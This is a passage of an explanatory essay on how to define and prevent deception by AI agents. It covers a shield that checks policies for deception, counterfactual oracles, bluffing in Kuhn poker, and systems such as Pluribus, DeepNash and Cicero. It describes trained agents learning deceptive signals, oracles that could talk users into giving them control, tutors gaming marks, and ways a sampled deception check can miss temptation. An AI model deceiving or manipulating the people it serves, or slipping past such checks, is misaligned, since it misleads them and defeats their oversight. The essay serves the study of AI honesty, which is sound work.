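A third commenter proposed that the AI aim for people to fully understand its evidence and arguments, but not for them to accept its conclusion. A doctor following this rule would succeed if her patient could explain the trial, even if he refused the drug. The rule makes little difference to the arithmetic lesson, because a pupil who understands the counting knows that the answer is 56.

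### Letting the AI keep its stake, with a check for deception

The monitor that preserved honest signals in the informing game, which Sahbane and colleagues call a shield, takes another approach. The agent keeps its whole reward, including what it gains through other people's beliefs, and the shield blocks only deceptive policies. Training goes like this:

1. The designers supply a policy that they know to be honest. This is the reference policy.
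2. The agent plays a round, and the algorithm calculates the best policy it can find.
3. The algorithm runs a deception check on that policy.
4. If the policy passes, it becomes the new reference. If it fails, the old reference stays, and the agent plays another round.

The check covers every setting of the game, meaning every combination of chance events. A policy fails if, in any setting, the agent intends the target's decision and the target believes a false claim that the agent doesn't believe. Roughly, the agent intends a decision if it would have been content to follow the reference policy had that decision been certain anyway.

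Suppose that in one round of the informing game the number is 0, but the agent would profit from a bet on 1. A deceptive agent signals 1, and its partner bets on 1. The bet shows that the partner believes the number is 1, which the agent knows is false. The agent also intended the bet, because it would have been willing to signal honestly if its partner had been certain to bet on 1 anyway. Its policy therefore fails the test for deception. The agent learned the honest policy, which passes in every setting.

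A tutor under a shield could still earn a point for every exam question the pupil gets right. It would have a good reason to find the swap, which loses two points, and the check would pass the lesson because everything the pupil comes to believe is true. Shielding restores teaching because it leaves that reason in place. But the tutor could also use any other method that raises marks without causing a false belief, such as frightening the pupil into reciting his tables every night.

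The demonstration is very limited. Each game has only one step, unlike a lesson. The partner never changes its strategy, whereas a real customer who caught a seller lying would stop listening. The designers also need an honest policy to start from, and nobody knows how reliably the method finds good policies from there.

Checking every setting is the hardest part to scale. The informing game has only six settings, but a situation with 30 independent yes-or-no facts has over a billion. Sahbane and colleagues suggest checking a random sample in larger problems, but a sample can miss the settings that matter. The agent in the informing game is tempted in only one round in ten, so ten random rounds would include no temptation about 35% of the time, letting the deceptive policy pass.

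### Answers that nobody reads

An oracle is an AI that can do nothing except answer questions. It can still affect the world through its answers, for example by talking its users into giving it more control. To remove this incentive, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose what they call a counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, and at random, a machine hides the oracle's answer from everybody, waits for the truth to emerge and scores the answer against it. They call this an erasure. In all other episodes people read the answer, and the oracle earns nothing:

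reward = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

*I* is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. *F* is the quantity being predicted, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a scoring rule whose average score is best when the answer equals the expected value of *F*. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best to predict what will happen if nobody reads it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If the network announced 6 for a company that would have made 6, the company made 7.8. The network learned to predict what the profit would be if no forecast were published, so its error fell to zero when nobody saw its forecasts but not when people did. A network trained to match the profit after publication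 would have announced 10.5 for the same company, because announcing 10.5 makes the profit 10.5.

A counterfactual oracle asked what 7 × 8 is answers 56. It has no reason to notice the pupil's confusion, because his beliefs don't affect the answer. Asking it for the best way to explain 7 × 8 to him doesn't work either. He never hears the explanation in an erased episode, so there is no result to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise point out that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment in the erased episodes.

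Their point suggests a way to get some teaching out of the design. Teachers could write several lessons and ask the oracle what mark this pupil would get after each. In an erasure, they would teach him one of the lessons, chosen at random, and use his exam result to score the oracle's forecast for that lesson. If the oracle predicted a much better mark after the lesson comparing 7 × 8 with 6 × 9, the teachers would learn what had confused him. But they would have to think of that lesson themselves, and the oracle could not help them teach an idea so new that nobody had written a lesson on it.

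A low-bandwidth oracle lets people read its answer and is rewarded for what follows, but it can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe. Such a tutor could choose among 32 vetted lessons and earn more when the pupil does better than someone who got a random lesson from the list. It would have a full stake in what the pupil learns. The restriction works only if the tutor is rewarded for each lesson separately. A tutor rewarded for a whole series could combine harmless lessons into a harmful sequence, because vetting the 32 lessons individually doesn't cover the 1,024 possible sequences of two.

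Counterfactual oracles can also support warnings, if someone asks. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that stop themselves from coming true. If the council asks how many cars will reach the collapsed bridge tonight, the oracle predicts how many would come if nobody heard the forecast. The council puts up a barrier, no cars arrive, and the oracle isn't penalized for being wrong. The paper also describes a variant where the erasures happen only in the AI's planning model, so nobody has to discard real answers.

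Using several oracles can defeat the design. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle may predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that the method is safer only to the extent that it makes a system blind to the consequences of its predictions. The paper also says that the versions researchers know how to build are less safe than some versions they don't know how to build.

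### Simplifications that are strictly false

Teachers often tell beginners things that aren't quite true. A tutor might say that multiplying means adding the same number repeatedly, which works for 7 × 8 but makes little sense for ½ × ¼. A judge who scores messages only on accuracy would prefer a general definition that the pupil can't follow. A more lenient judge would have to estimate how much the pupil can understand, which again means predicting the pupil's beliefs.

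Rewarding a tutor for a pupil's accurate beliefs can favour teaching a simplification. Suppose the pupil would get every whole-number question right and every fraction question wrong if he learned a simple rule, but half of all questions right if he struggled through the general one. On a test with 18 whole-number questions and 2 on fractions, he would score 18 with the simple rule and 10 with the general rule. On a later test with 5 whole-number questions and 15 on fractions, he would score 5 with the simple rule and still 10 with the general one. A tutor rewarded only on the first test has no reason to mention that the simple rule fails on fractions.

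The deception check would probably pass this simplification, because it tests whether the agent intends the pupil's decisions. The tutor wants the right answers that the rule produces and gains nothing from the wrong ones. But the check would flag a useful simplification that works by changing what the beginner does. Suppose a guide tells a novice forager that mushrooms with white gills are poisonous. The deadly death cap has white gills, but so do edible oyster mushrooms. When the novice finds an oyster mushroom, the guide knows it is safe but still wants him to leave it, because a beginner who makes exceptions may one day pick a death cap. The novice acts as though he had seen that the mushroom was poisonous, and would have picked it had he known it was safe. By Sahbane and colleagues' test, he has a false belief and the guide has deceived him.

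The guide's advice still fails the check if the guide says only that beginners should leave anything with white gills. This advice is honest, and the novice may understand that this mushroom could be edible. But he leaves it, and he would have picked it had he known it was safe. Because the definition is based only on conduct, it counts his caution as a false belief.

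## Why does a ban on causing false beliefs forbid bluffing?

A poker player who bluffs wants her opponent to overrate her hand, and when he does, she knows he is wrong. A rule against intentionally causing false beliefs forbids this unless it includes an exception, and the formal version of the rule has none. A finer test of belief would permit the mushroom guide, since a novice who is only being cautious doesn't really believe anything false, but it would still forbid the bluff.

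### Three conditions

Sahbane and colleagues define deception for structural causal games, which are causal influence diagrams with more than one agent. An agent *S* deceives a target *T* about a claim *φ* if:

1. *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision.
2. *T* believes *φ*, and *φ* is false.
3. *S* does not believe *φ*.

Belief and intention have the same conduct-based meanings here as in the shield's deception check.

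The third condition excuses honest mistakes. A navigation assistant with a faulty sensor may send a driver on a detour around a safe bridge, but it relies on the same false report that she does. The first condition excuses accidents, such as when somebody forgets to switch off a hall light and it happens to keep a burglar away.

The definition has no condition about what the target agreed to, what he stands to lose or who started the conflict. The witness who lays a false trail meets all three of its conditions. The gang believes she is in the north, because it searches there as it would if it had watched her arrive, and it would search elsewhere if it had seen her travel south. She intends to cause that belief, since she wouldn't buy the ticket if the gang were certain to go north anyway. She also knows that she isn't there.

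The surprise party is a less clear case. The hosts want the woman to come to the restaurant, but they also want to see her surprise at the door, so they would keep the secret even if she were certain to come. By the test, they don't intend her decision. If she would have come at the same hour in the same clothes had she known about the forty guests, then by the conduct test she has no belief about the party. The plain-language ban forbids the party, but the formal definition can fail to cover it.

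### A weak defender holds the fort

In a small war game from Sahbane and colleagues, *S* defends a fort and is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. *S* knows which. *S* either holds the fort or retreats, and *T* sees this and decides whether to attack. *T* wants to attack only a weak defender. *S* gets 2 points if *T* doesn't attack, plus 1 point for holding if strong or retreating if weak.

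*T* attacks whenever *S* retreats and never when *S* holds. *S* can hold whatever its strength, or honestly retreat when weak:

| Defender's strength | Always hold | Hold only if strong |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (90%) | 3 | 3 |
| Weak (10%) | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 2.9 | 2.8 |

The averages are 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 and 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Without restrictions, the agent learned to hold every time.

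A weak defender *S* who holds the fort meets all three conditions. The attacker *T* stays away, as it would if it saw that *S* was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that *S* was weak. *T* therefore falsely believes that *S* is strong. *S* knows that it is weak. *S* also intends *T* to stay away, because if *T* were certain to do so anyway, *S* would retreat and collect 3 points instead of 2.

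Oddly, *T* learns nothing from watching *S* hold. *S* holds whether it is strong or weak, so *T* gives strength a probability of 90% before and after. The weak defender has only withheld a retreat that would have revealed its weakness. The first condition requires *S* to have caused the decision, but no condition requires *S* to have caused the belief, so the formal rule forbids some cases of keeping quiet that the plain wording arguably allows.

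Both of the researchers' training methods led to the honest policy. The shield rejected the policy of always holding because it is deceptive. The path-specific objective cut the link from the defender's move to the attack, so the defender could earn only the single point for making the move that suits its strength, and a weak defender earns that point by retreating. An influence ban works better here than in the informing game because the defender still has something to gain from its own move.

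The loss from honesty looks small at 0.1 points, but it falls entirely on the weak defender, whom *T* attacks every time. *T* benefits from the ban, choosing correctly in every round instead of nine in ten. Whether that is a good result depends on which side is in the right, which the definition doesn't take into account.

### Poker with three cards

The war game has one lie in it, and the liar gains by telling it. In poker, a single bluff may gain nothing on average, but players still need to bluff. The smallest game that shows this comes from the mathematician Harold Kuhn, who simplified poker enough to work out every best strategy in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950).

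Each of two players puts one chip in the pot and draws one card from a pack of three. Kuhn numbered the cards 1, 2 and 3, but jack, queen and king are easier to follow. The first player (she) either checks, passing without betting, or bets one more chip. If she checks, the second player (he) can check too or bet one chip. If both check, the higher card wins the other player's chip. A player facing a bet can fold and lose one chip, or call by matching the bet. After a call, the higher card wins two chips.

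Nobody should call with the jack or fold the king. Betting the queen is pointless, because a king will call and a jack will fold. The players still have to decide how often to bet the jack, how often to call with the queen, and whether the first player should open by betting the king.

In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy. After a check, he always bets the king and bets the jack one time in three. When facing a bet, he calls with the queen one time in three. The first player has a range of equilibrium strategies. She may open by betting the king as often as she likes, provided she bets the jack a third as often and adjusts how often she calls with the queen. At one end of the range, she checks every hand. If he bets, she calls with the king, folds the jack and calls with the queen one time in three.

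Both players use deceptive moves in these solutions. Betting the jack makes a hand look strong, and checking the king makes a hand look weak. Both moves are bluffs in the wide sense, but Kuhn calls only the first "bluffing" and calls the second "underbidding".

Six deals are possible, all equally likely. If she checks every hand, her average results are:

| She holds | He holds | What happens | Her average |
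|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | Both check | −1 |
| Jack | King | He bets, she folds | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | He bets 1/3 of the time, she calls 1/3 of those bets | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | He bets, she calls 1/3 of the time | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | He bets 1/3 of the time, she calls | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | Both check | +1 |

In the third row, he checks his jack two times in three, and she wins 1. When he bets it, she loses 1 by folding two times in three and wins 2 by calling one time in three, which averages zero. Her average for the row is therefore 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3. The six results add up to −1/3, and dividing by six gives −1/18, so she loses one chip every 18 hands on average. Kuhn thought this was plausibly because she has to act first.

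### Three times out of four

Suppose she holds the queen, has checked, and now faces a bet. He has the jack or the king, and before the bet each was equally likely. He always bets the king and bets the jack one time in three:

P(king | bet) = 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4

Her posterior is calibrated, because the king turns up in three out of four hands where she gives it a 75% probability. But whenever he is bluffing, his bet has raised her probability for something false from 50% to 75%. This difference between her accuracy on average and in a single hand matters to anyone who judges influence by its average accuracy.

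If she folds, she loses 1. If she calls, she also loses 1 on average, because she has a 75% chance of losing 2 and a 25% chance of winning 2. He bluffs one time in three to make her indifferent between folding and calling. She would always fold the queen if he bluffed less and always call if he bluffed more.

The conduct test does badly here. She folds two times in three and calls one time in three, at random, and her probability that he has the king is 75% throughout. When she folds, she acts as though she had seen the king, so by the test she believes that he has it. When she calls, by the test she believes that he has the jack. So his bluff counts as deception when she folds but not when she calls, because her belief is then true. The shield would still reject his strategy, since it rejects any policy that deceives in even one setting.

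The intention test also needs care. In the war game, Sahbane and colleagues apply it by fixing the target's policy. Suppose the first player bets the jack and the designer fixes her opponent's move as a pass, Kuhn's word for both checking and folding. She still prefers to bet, because a pass after her bet gives her the pot, while a pass after her check leads to a showdown, which her jack loses. Since she wouldn't be content to play honestly even with her opponent's move fixed, the test detects no intention and allows the bluff.

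Suppose instead that she checks the king, hoping that he will bet, and the designer fixes his move as a bet. She wins two chips whether she checks or bets, so the test does find intention. A mechanical test could therefore forbid hiding a king and permit betting a jack. This odd result comes from how the designer represents the game. The bluffer wants the pot, and she would be willing to check if she were certain of getting it. If the designer treats winning the pot as the outcome, the test finds her bluff intentional too, as card players would.

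### What the bans cost

Suppose that a false-belief ban stops the second player from ever betting the jack. A bet after a check now always means the king, so she folds her queen every time. She can also improve her opening, by betting the king always and the jack one time in three. Let *c* be the chance that he calls with the queen. Her results over the six deals, in the same order as before, are:

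(−1/3 − *c*) − 4/3 + 1 − 1 + 1 + (1 + *c*) = 1/3

How often he calls with the queen makes no difference, because calling less often loses him as much against her jacks as it saves him against her kings. She now wins 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. He can hold her to that by calling with the queen one time in three, but he can't do better. Without the ban, he would win 1/18 of a chip per hand on average with best play, so the ban moves 1/9 of a chip per hand from him to her.

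This money came from his kings, which she sometimes called with a queen because he might have been bluffing. The bluffs themselves did no better than checking. Against her old strategy, betting the jack loses him 2 against a king and breaks even against a queen, an average loss of 1, and checking it also loses 1.

So the ban would lower his payoff only if she noticed that he had stopped bluffing and changed how she played. Sahbane and colleagues kept the target's strategy fixed in their experiments, and a test of that kind on this game would show no loss from honesty.

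A ban on betting the jack doesn't hurt the first player, because checking every hand was already one of her best strategies. But checking every hand also hides her king. Suppose that she must always bet the king and never bet the jack. Her check then tells him that she doesn't have the king, so if he holds the jack, he knows that she has the queen. To stop him from betting the jack every time, she has to call with the queen two times in three, so she loses more when he has the king. He folds his queen whenever she bets, because he knows that she has the king. Her results for the six possible deals are −1, −1, +1, −5/3, +1 and +1, which add up to −2/3, or −1/9 per hand.

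| Rule | Her average per hand |
|---|---|
| No ban | −1/18 |
| He may never bet the jack | +1/18 |
| She may never bet the jack | −1/18 |
| She may never bet the jack and must always bet the king | −1/9 |
| Neither may bet the jack | 0 |

Nobody would call it a lie when she checks with a king, but forcing her to reveal it doubles her losses. A ban that also covers concealment therefore hurts her more than a ban on only pretending to be strong. A ban that binds both players isn't neutral either, because her opponent loses his small advantage.

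The effect of a ban on bluffing also depends on the size of the bet. In the basic game, a bet equals the chip that each player puts in at the start, but Kuhn also solved the game for other sizes. If a bet is half that stake, the first player's only best strategy is to always bet the king and to bet the jack one time in five, so banning her jack bets would worsen her expected result. If a bet is twice the stake, neither player bets the jack in best play, so the ban would not change their expected results.

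These results aren't limited to two-player games. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) describes a version with three players and four cards, whose known equilibria also include bets on weak cards and checks on strong ones.

### Systems that learned to bluff

Kuhn observed that people generally put bluffing down to psychology, which supposedly placed poker beyond mathematics. Programs have since learned to bluff without being given any psychology. Pluribus, built by Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, plays no-limit Texas hold'em poker against five opponents. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) that it learned by playing against copies of itself, at random at first, and used no records of human play. After each simulated hand, it worked out how much better or worse its other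 options would have done, and then chose the better ones more often.

Carnegie Mellon University reports that, in one experiment, Pluribus came out ahead over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from 13 who had each won more than $1 million. The university also published a clip of it winning a hand, captioned as a "massive bluff". In Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, Noam Brown, one of its developers, explained that it bluffs because its opponents would learn to fold if it bet only its good hands. The second player has the same problem under the ban, in a game with fewer cards. Facebook AI adds that always bluffing also fails, because it is too predictable.

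In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns the rank of an enemy piece only when it meets one of their own. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepNash, a DeepMind system that learned the game by playing itself. It won 42 of 50 ranked online matches against strong human players.

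In one match, DeepNash chased an 8 with a Scout, a piece of rank 2, as though the Scout were the 10. The opponent led the Scout towards his Spy, which can capture a 10, and lost the Spy. Another time, DeepNash moved its real 10 in a way that made the opponent think it was a weaker piece bluffing, so he attacked it and lost an 8. DeepNash also declined to capture a 6 with its 9, probably to keep the 9's rank secret, much as the first player in Kuhn poker checks her king.

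DeepNash was trained only to find an equilibrium, and it keeps no explicit estimate of which pieces its opponent has. Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "deception" because a human observer would naturally describe the play that way. A monitor that looked inside DeepNash for plans about the opponent's beliefs might therefore find none. A definition based on conduct could still cover the bluff with the Scout, since the opponent acted as he would have towards a 10.

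The learning method seems to matter little to whether an agent bluffs. Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, trained two agents against each other for 100,000 games of a simplified poker. One used CFR, the family of methods behind Pluribus. The other, a deep Q-network, learned from experience what each action tends to earn. Both agents bluffed. The CFR agent tried it more often, but opponents folded to about the same share of each agent's bluffs. Neither agent trained long enough to guarantee equilibrium play, so the difference in how often the two bluffed may not be stable.

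Their formal definition of a bluff shows how hard the rule is to write down. A player bluffs if her hand is weaker than an observer would expect from her action and if the action earns more than playing passively. In Kuhn poker, the jack, queen and king count as 1, 2 and 3. An opponent holding the queen who sees a bet expects an average card of 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 1 = 2.5, so betting the jack meets the first condition. But in equilibrium, betting the jack after a check earns exactly as much as checking it, so the definition excludes the best-known bluff in game theory. To count bluffs, the researchers used rougher rules, such as treating any raise with an unpaired card below a ten as an attempted bluff.

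Pluribus plays the same strategy against everyone. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained an agent that reads the record of earlier hands against the same opponent and adapts to that opponent. Against a set of weak opponents in Kuhn poker, it won about 0.38 betting units per hand, while an agent trained only against past versions of itself won about 0.03.

Such an agent uses bluffs differently. Suppose the second player discovers that the first checks every hand and always folds her queen to a bet. Betting the jack now wins 1 against a queen and loses 2 against a king, an average of −1/2. Checking it always loses 1, so he should bet it every time. He is then exploiting a particular person's weakness rather than bluffing just often enough to stay unpredictable, but the false-belief ban treats both kinds of bluffing alike. Exploiting a weakness is closer to what the conspiracy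 feed does than anything in Pluribus's fixed strategy.

### When a dataset counts the bluff as a lie

Game theorists use the word "deceptive" freely. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) applies it to both betting a jack and checking a king in Kuhn poker. This usage is harmless, but the word matters more when researchers use it to label data for measuring or correcting a model's honesty.

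In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) study at what point in its reasoning a language model becomes committed to deceiving someone. They put four models in five situations. One is the card game Bluff, in which a player lays cards face down and announces their rank. In the others, a guide directs someone through a maze, an investment adviser works on commission, a used-car seller knows about hidden defects, and a job candidate negotiates an offer. Nobody tells the models to deceive. A program with access to all the information assigns the labels, and in Bluff it labels a move deceptive whenever the announced rank differs from the cards.

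The card game supplies a fifth of the 100,000 reasoning traces. Its false announcements get the same label as an adviser's advice to a client to buy the worst product because it pays the highest commission. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that their labels don't track intent or the way people use language in context. In their maze example, any move off the shortest route counts as deceptive, even if the guide just made a mistake.

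Averaging such labels across situations can make very different models look alike. Suppose a test covers five equally weighted situations, including a card game and a car sale. A model that lies about its cards half the time and is honest everywhere else has a deception rate of 10%. A model that misleads half of its car buyers and is honest everywhere else has the same rate, but most people would let only the first model sell cars.

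The same mixture affects attempts to make a model more honest. Merrill and Srivastava looked for the attention heads that support the decision to deceive. Attention heads are small components that carry information between the words a model is processing. They picked the heads using the card game alone, then replaced the heads' activity with activity from an honest continuation. This reduced the likelihood of the deceptive sentence by 45.5% to 75.4% in the card game, depending on the model, and by 30.7% to 77.3% in the other four situations. Replacing the activity of randomly chosen heads usually had an effect of less than 15%.

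In a further test on one model, the researchers nudged the same attention heads while the model wrote, and its average deception rate fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. Part of that drop came from the model bluffing less at cards, which isn't a useful gain in honesty.

Another benchmark rewards the same behaviour. In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) had seven language models play 1,000 hands of Texas hold'em and scored them on nine skills, including "Bluffing / Deception". A model scores well on this skill when it deliberately bets aggressively with a weak hand and the bluff succeeds. Another language model reads the player's reasoning to judge whether the bluff was intentional. Grok 4 scored highest, with 0.83 out of 1. Intention earns a model points here, but under the causal-game definition it is one of the conditions that make the same bet a deception.

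A developer who trained a model on both benchmarks would reward and penalise the same kind of move. Labelling the game separately would remove the contradiction, but may not be enough. The heads that Merrill and Srivastava found with the card game also supported deception in car sales and investment advice, so in these models bluffing and lying to a customer seem to rely partly on the same heads. Training that suppresses one could weaken the other, even if every label were correct.

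## Does agreement to the rules excuse a bluff, a decoy or a surprise?

A poker player who bluffs and a seller who invents a fund's returns both want someone to believe something false. On one view, the bluff wrongs nobody because the opponent agreed to play a game in which a bet doesn't promise a good hand. The seller's client made no such agreement and only wanted to know how the fund had done. A designer who accepts this view could keep the ban on causing false beliefs and exempt whatever the players have agreed to.

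Agreement to the rules excuses a bluff, a decoy or a surprise only if the target knows the rules, enters freely and risks nothing beyond the game. A child who joins a poker game thinking that a big bet always means a good hand doesn't know that bluffing is allowed. An employee whose manager makes her join the weekly game knows the rules but hasn't chosen to play. A treasurer who bets his club's savings has chosen to play, but if he loses, the members lose their money.

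People spend poker winnings outside the game, so the condition about stakes can only mean that nobody except the players can lose, and that no player can lose more than he put up.

### Bluffing over the price of a house

Albert Carr extended the argument from card games to business in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (Harvard Business Review, 1968). He thought ordinary business practice breaks ordinary moral rules, that most business people accept this, and that anyone who refuses to join in is at a serious disadvantage. He concluded that the practices are legitimate because business, like a game, has its own ethics. Carr compared most business bluffing to bluffing in poker, which "does not reflect on the morality of the bluffer".

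*Of Dice and Men*, a later critique, points out that Carr conflates games in general with poker, although only some games involve bluffing. Amateur tennis players call their own lines, for example, and a player who calls a good ball out is cheating. So even if business is a game, its rules might not permit bluffing. The critique also objects that Carr confuses business as a whole with business as one player sees it. The distinction matters for consent because business deals affect people who aren't players, such as a factory's neighbours and a pension fund's members.

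In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, the philosopher Thomas Carson (1993) raises a different problem with the analogy between poker and business. Poker players mostly bluff without words, by raising on a weak hand or looking calm, whereas business people usually bluff by saying something false. In his example, a house seller tells a buyer that $90,000 is absolutely her lowest price when she would accept $80,000. By the usual dictionary definition she is lying, since she deliberately says something false to deceive the buyer.

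Carson rejects that definition. Suppose a witness gives false testimony under oath, knowing that the jury has seen a video of the crime and will not believe him. He doesn't intend to deceive anyone, but he is surely lying. Carson thinks lying is saying something false while guaranteeing that it is true. Statements carry this guarantee by default, but the setting can cancel it, and he argues that in his society statements about one's lowest price rarely carry it. He had argued the opposite in an earlier paper with two colleagues. Carson notes that Kant once held a similar view, saying in his early lectures that a false statement is a lie only if the speaker has led others to think that he means to tell the truth.

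A false price limit can be deceptive even if it isn't a lie. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Bluffing and Deception* (2015), Carson says that deception can be defined as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, which is what the false-belief ban forbids. He says this deception is usually acceptable if the negotiator has good reason to think that the other side is doing the same, and usually unacceptable if she has no such reason.

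Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose the house buyer would pay up to $95,000, and the two sides always settle halfway between the limits they state:

| Seller says her lowest price is | Buyer says his highest price is | Sale price |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 (true) | $95,000 (true) | $87,500 |
| $90,000 (false) | $95,000 (true) | $92,500 |
| $80,000 (true) | $85,000 (false) | $82,500 |
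| $90,000 (false) | $85,000 (false) | $87,500 |

Either side can gain $5,000 by bluffing an honest opponent. When both bluff, the price is the same as if both had been honest, but somebody has to back down first and some sales will fall through. Carson's rule permits bluffing in the last row and forbids it in the two rows above.

Carson's reason for allowing bluffs is closer to self-defence than to consent. On Carr's view, a first-time seller who truthfully says she would take $80,000 has entered the game, so the buyer may bluff her. Carson says most people think it wrong to take advantage of an unusually honest or naive negotiator, and he agrees. In practice, he lets negotiators assume that the other side's stated limits are false unless they have evidence to the contrary, but they can't assume this about someone who has stated no limit.

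Carson also notes that a bluff can work on someone who doesn't believe it. A buyer who hears a high figure may panic and make a rash offer, or react in a way that shows how badly he needs the house. A ban on causing false beliefs doesn't cover these effects.

### What lawyers may say about price

Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adapt into their own rules, forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. According to the official comment, this ordinarily doesn't cover estimates of price or value, or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, because under the accepted conventions of negotiation people don't usually take these as statements of material fact.

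So a lawyer may say that his client won't take less than $90,000 when he knows that she would, but he may not invent another buyer who has offered $90,000. Carson once met something like the second case while he and his wife were haggling over a used car. A colleague of the salesman picked up a phone across the showroom, and the phone on their salesman's desk rang at once. The salesman then loudly discussed a $3,500 offer for the same car. If nobody was making that offer, the salesman was inventing a fact, and the comment would not excuse a lawyer who did the same.

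US labour law makes a similar distinction. In a 1956 case, the Supreme Court required both sides in labour negotiations to be honest in claims such as what a company can afford to pay. Carson reports that this duty covers only objectively verifiable statements, not statements about a side's intentions.

A monitor could apply this kind of rule more easily than Carson's. It would have to recognise whether a false statement concerned the speaker's price limit or the condition of the roof, but it wouldn't need to know what the other side expected. However, the comment relies on a convention that lawyers know and members of the public may not. When a lawyer bluffs a layman who is selling his own house, the rule permits it based on an agreement the layman may never have made.

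### Knowing the rules and knowing the strategies

In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In the weaker version of the agreement, only the rules are common knowledge, meaning who is playing, what each player may do and what everyone stands to win or lose. In the stronger version, the strategies are common knowledge too, so each player also knows how often the others bluff.

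Knowing only the rules leaves a player open to a good deal. An example by the economists Ettinger and Jehiel uses this game, where the numbers are what the second player pays the first:

| | Second player picks Left | Second player picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| First player picks Up | 5 | 3 |
| First player picks Down | 0 | 7 |

The two players play the game twice. Half of all first players are simple and always pick Up. The other half are clever and pick Up in the first round and Down in the second. The second player knows that clever players pick Up half the time overall, but he hasn't noticed that they always do so in the first round. After seeing Up, he therefore calculates the chance that he faces a simple player as 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. This puts the chance of another Up at five in six, which gives Right an expected loss of 3.67 and Left 4.17. He picks Right, and loses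 7 when a clever player picks Down. The correct chance that he faces a simple player is one half, which gives Left an expected loss of 2.5 and Right 5.

Nobody hid a rule from him, so under the weaker version he has no complaint. People mostly accept this at a poker table, where the better player is supposed to win, but much less readily from a bank that has studied how its customers misjudge risk. The stronger version would protect him, but hardly any real game meets it. The professionals who played Pluribus, for example, knew the rules of poker but not Pluribus's strategy.

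Even the stronger version does not stop deception from happening. Joel Sobel, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, separates several ideas that everyday language runs together. In Sobel (2020), *Lying and Deception in Games*, a sender knows the state of the world and sends a message, and a receiver reads it and makes a choice. He defines his terms like this:

- A message is a lie if it has an accepted meaning and that meaning is false in the actual state. The definition takes no account of how the receiver reacts.
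- A message is deceptive if the sender had another message available that would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth.
- A message is damaging if another available message would have led the receiver to a choice that turned out better for him.
- A bluff is a deceptive move that the sender would not have made if the receiver had known the truth.

"Closer to the truth" has an exact meaning. A message *m* is deceptive in state *θ* if, for some other message *n* that gives the true state a probability above zero:

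*μ*(· | *m*) = *p* × *μ*(· | *n*) + (1 − *p*) × *ρ*

Here *μ*(· | *m*) is the probabilities the receiver assigns to the possible states after hearing *m*, *p* is a number below 1, and *ρ* is a belief that gives the true state no chance. A deceptive message therefore leaves the receiver with a blend of a belief he could have held and one that rules out the true state.

Suppose every house seller overstates her lowest price by exactly $10,000, and every buyer knows this and subtracts it. The sellers are all lying but deceive nobody. Sobel makes the same point about inflated letters of recommendation that readers discount.

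Suppose instead that half of all sellers would take $80,000, the other half would take nothing below $90,000, and they all say "$90,000". A buyer who knows this gives each kind of seller a 50% chance, both before and after hearing the claim. But he would have believed a flexible seller who admitted she would take $80,000. A flexible seller's claim of "$90,000" is therefore deceptive, with *p* equal to one half, even though it didn't change his estimate. Because this definition depends on beliefs instead of conduct, betting the jack in Kuhn poker is deceptive whether or not the opponent folds.

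The website Theology of Work summarises Carr as saying that bluffing isn't deception, since everyone knows the rules. By Sobel's definitions that is wrong, because a player who knows the rules can still be misled about a particular hand, as in Kuhn poker. If agreement to the rules makes a bluff acceptable, it must do so by excusing the deception.

Sobel's definition would make a poor ban by itself, because it also covers a sender who tells only part of the truth when she could tell all of it. Under such a ban, a card player would have to show his hand. But Sobel's model gives a reason someone might agree to be misled. An adviser whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's will sometimes steer him to a worse choice, and the listener knows it. He still prefers this advice to advice that carries no information, so allowing some damaging messages can leave him better off on average.

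### Cicero's promises

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Promises are not binding, and players expect betrayal. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a Meta system that negotiates in ordinary English. In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than double the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

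Cicero could have lied within the rules, but its makers tried to keep it honest. A planning program chose Cicero's moves and the moves to seek from its partner, and a language model wrote messages to fit them. To train the language model, the researchers labelled old messages with the moves they implied, using a second model that had learned only from games in which players seemed to be telling the truth. In a small test, the labels matched the messages 97% of the time. Bakhtin and colleagues say that tying messages to Cicero's real plans maximised its honesty, at the risk of revealing to opponents where it would attack.

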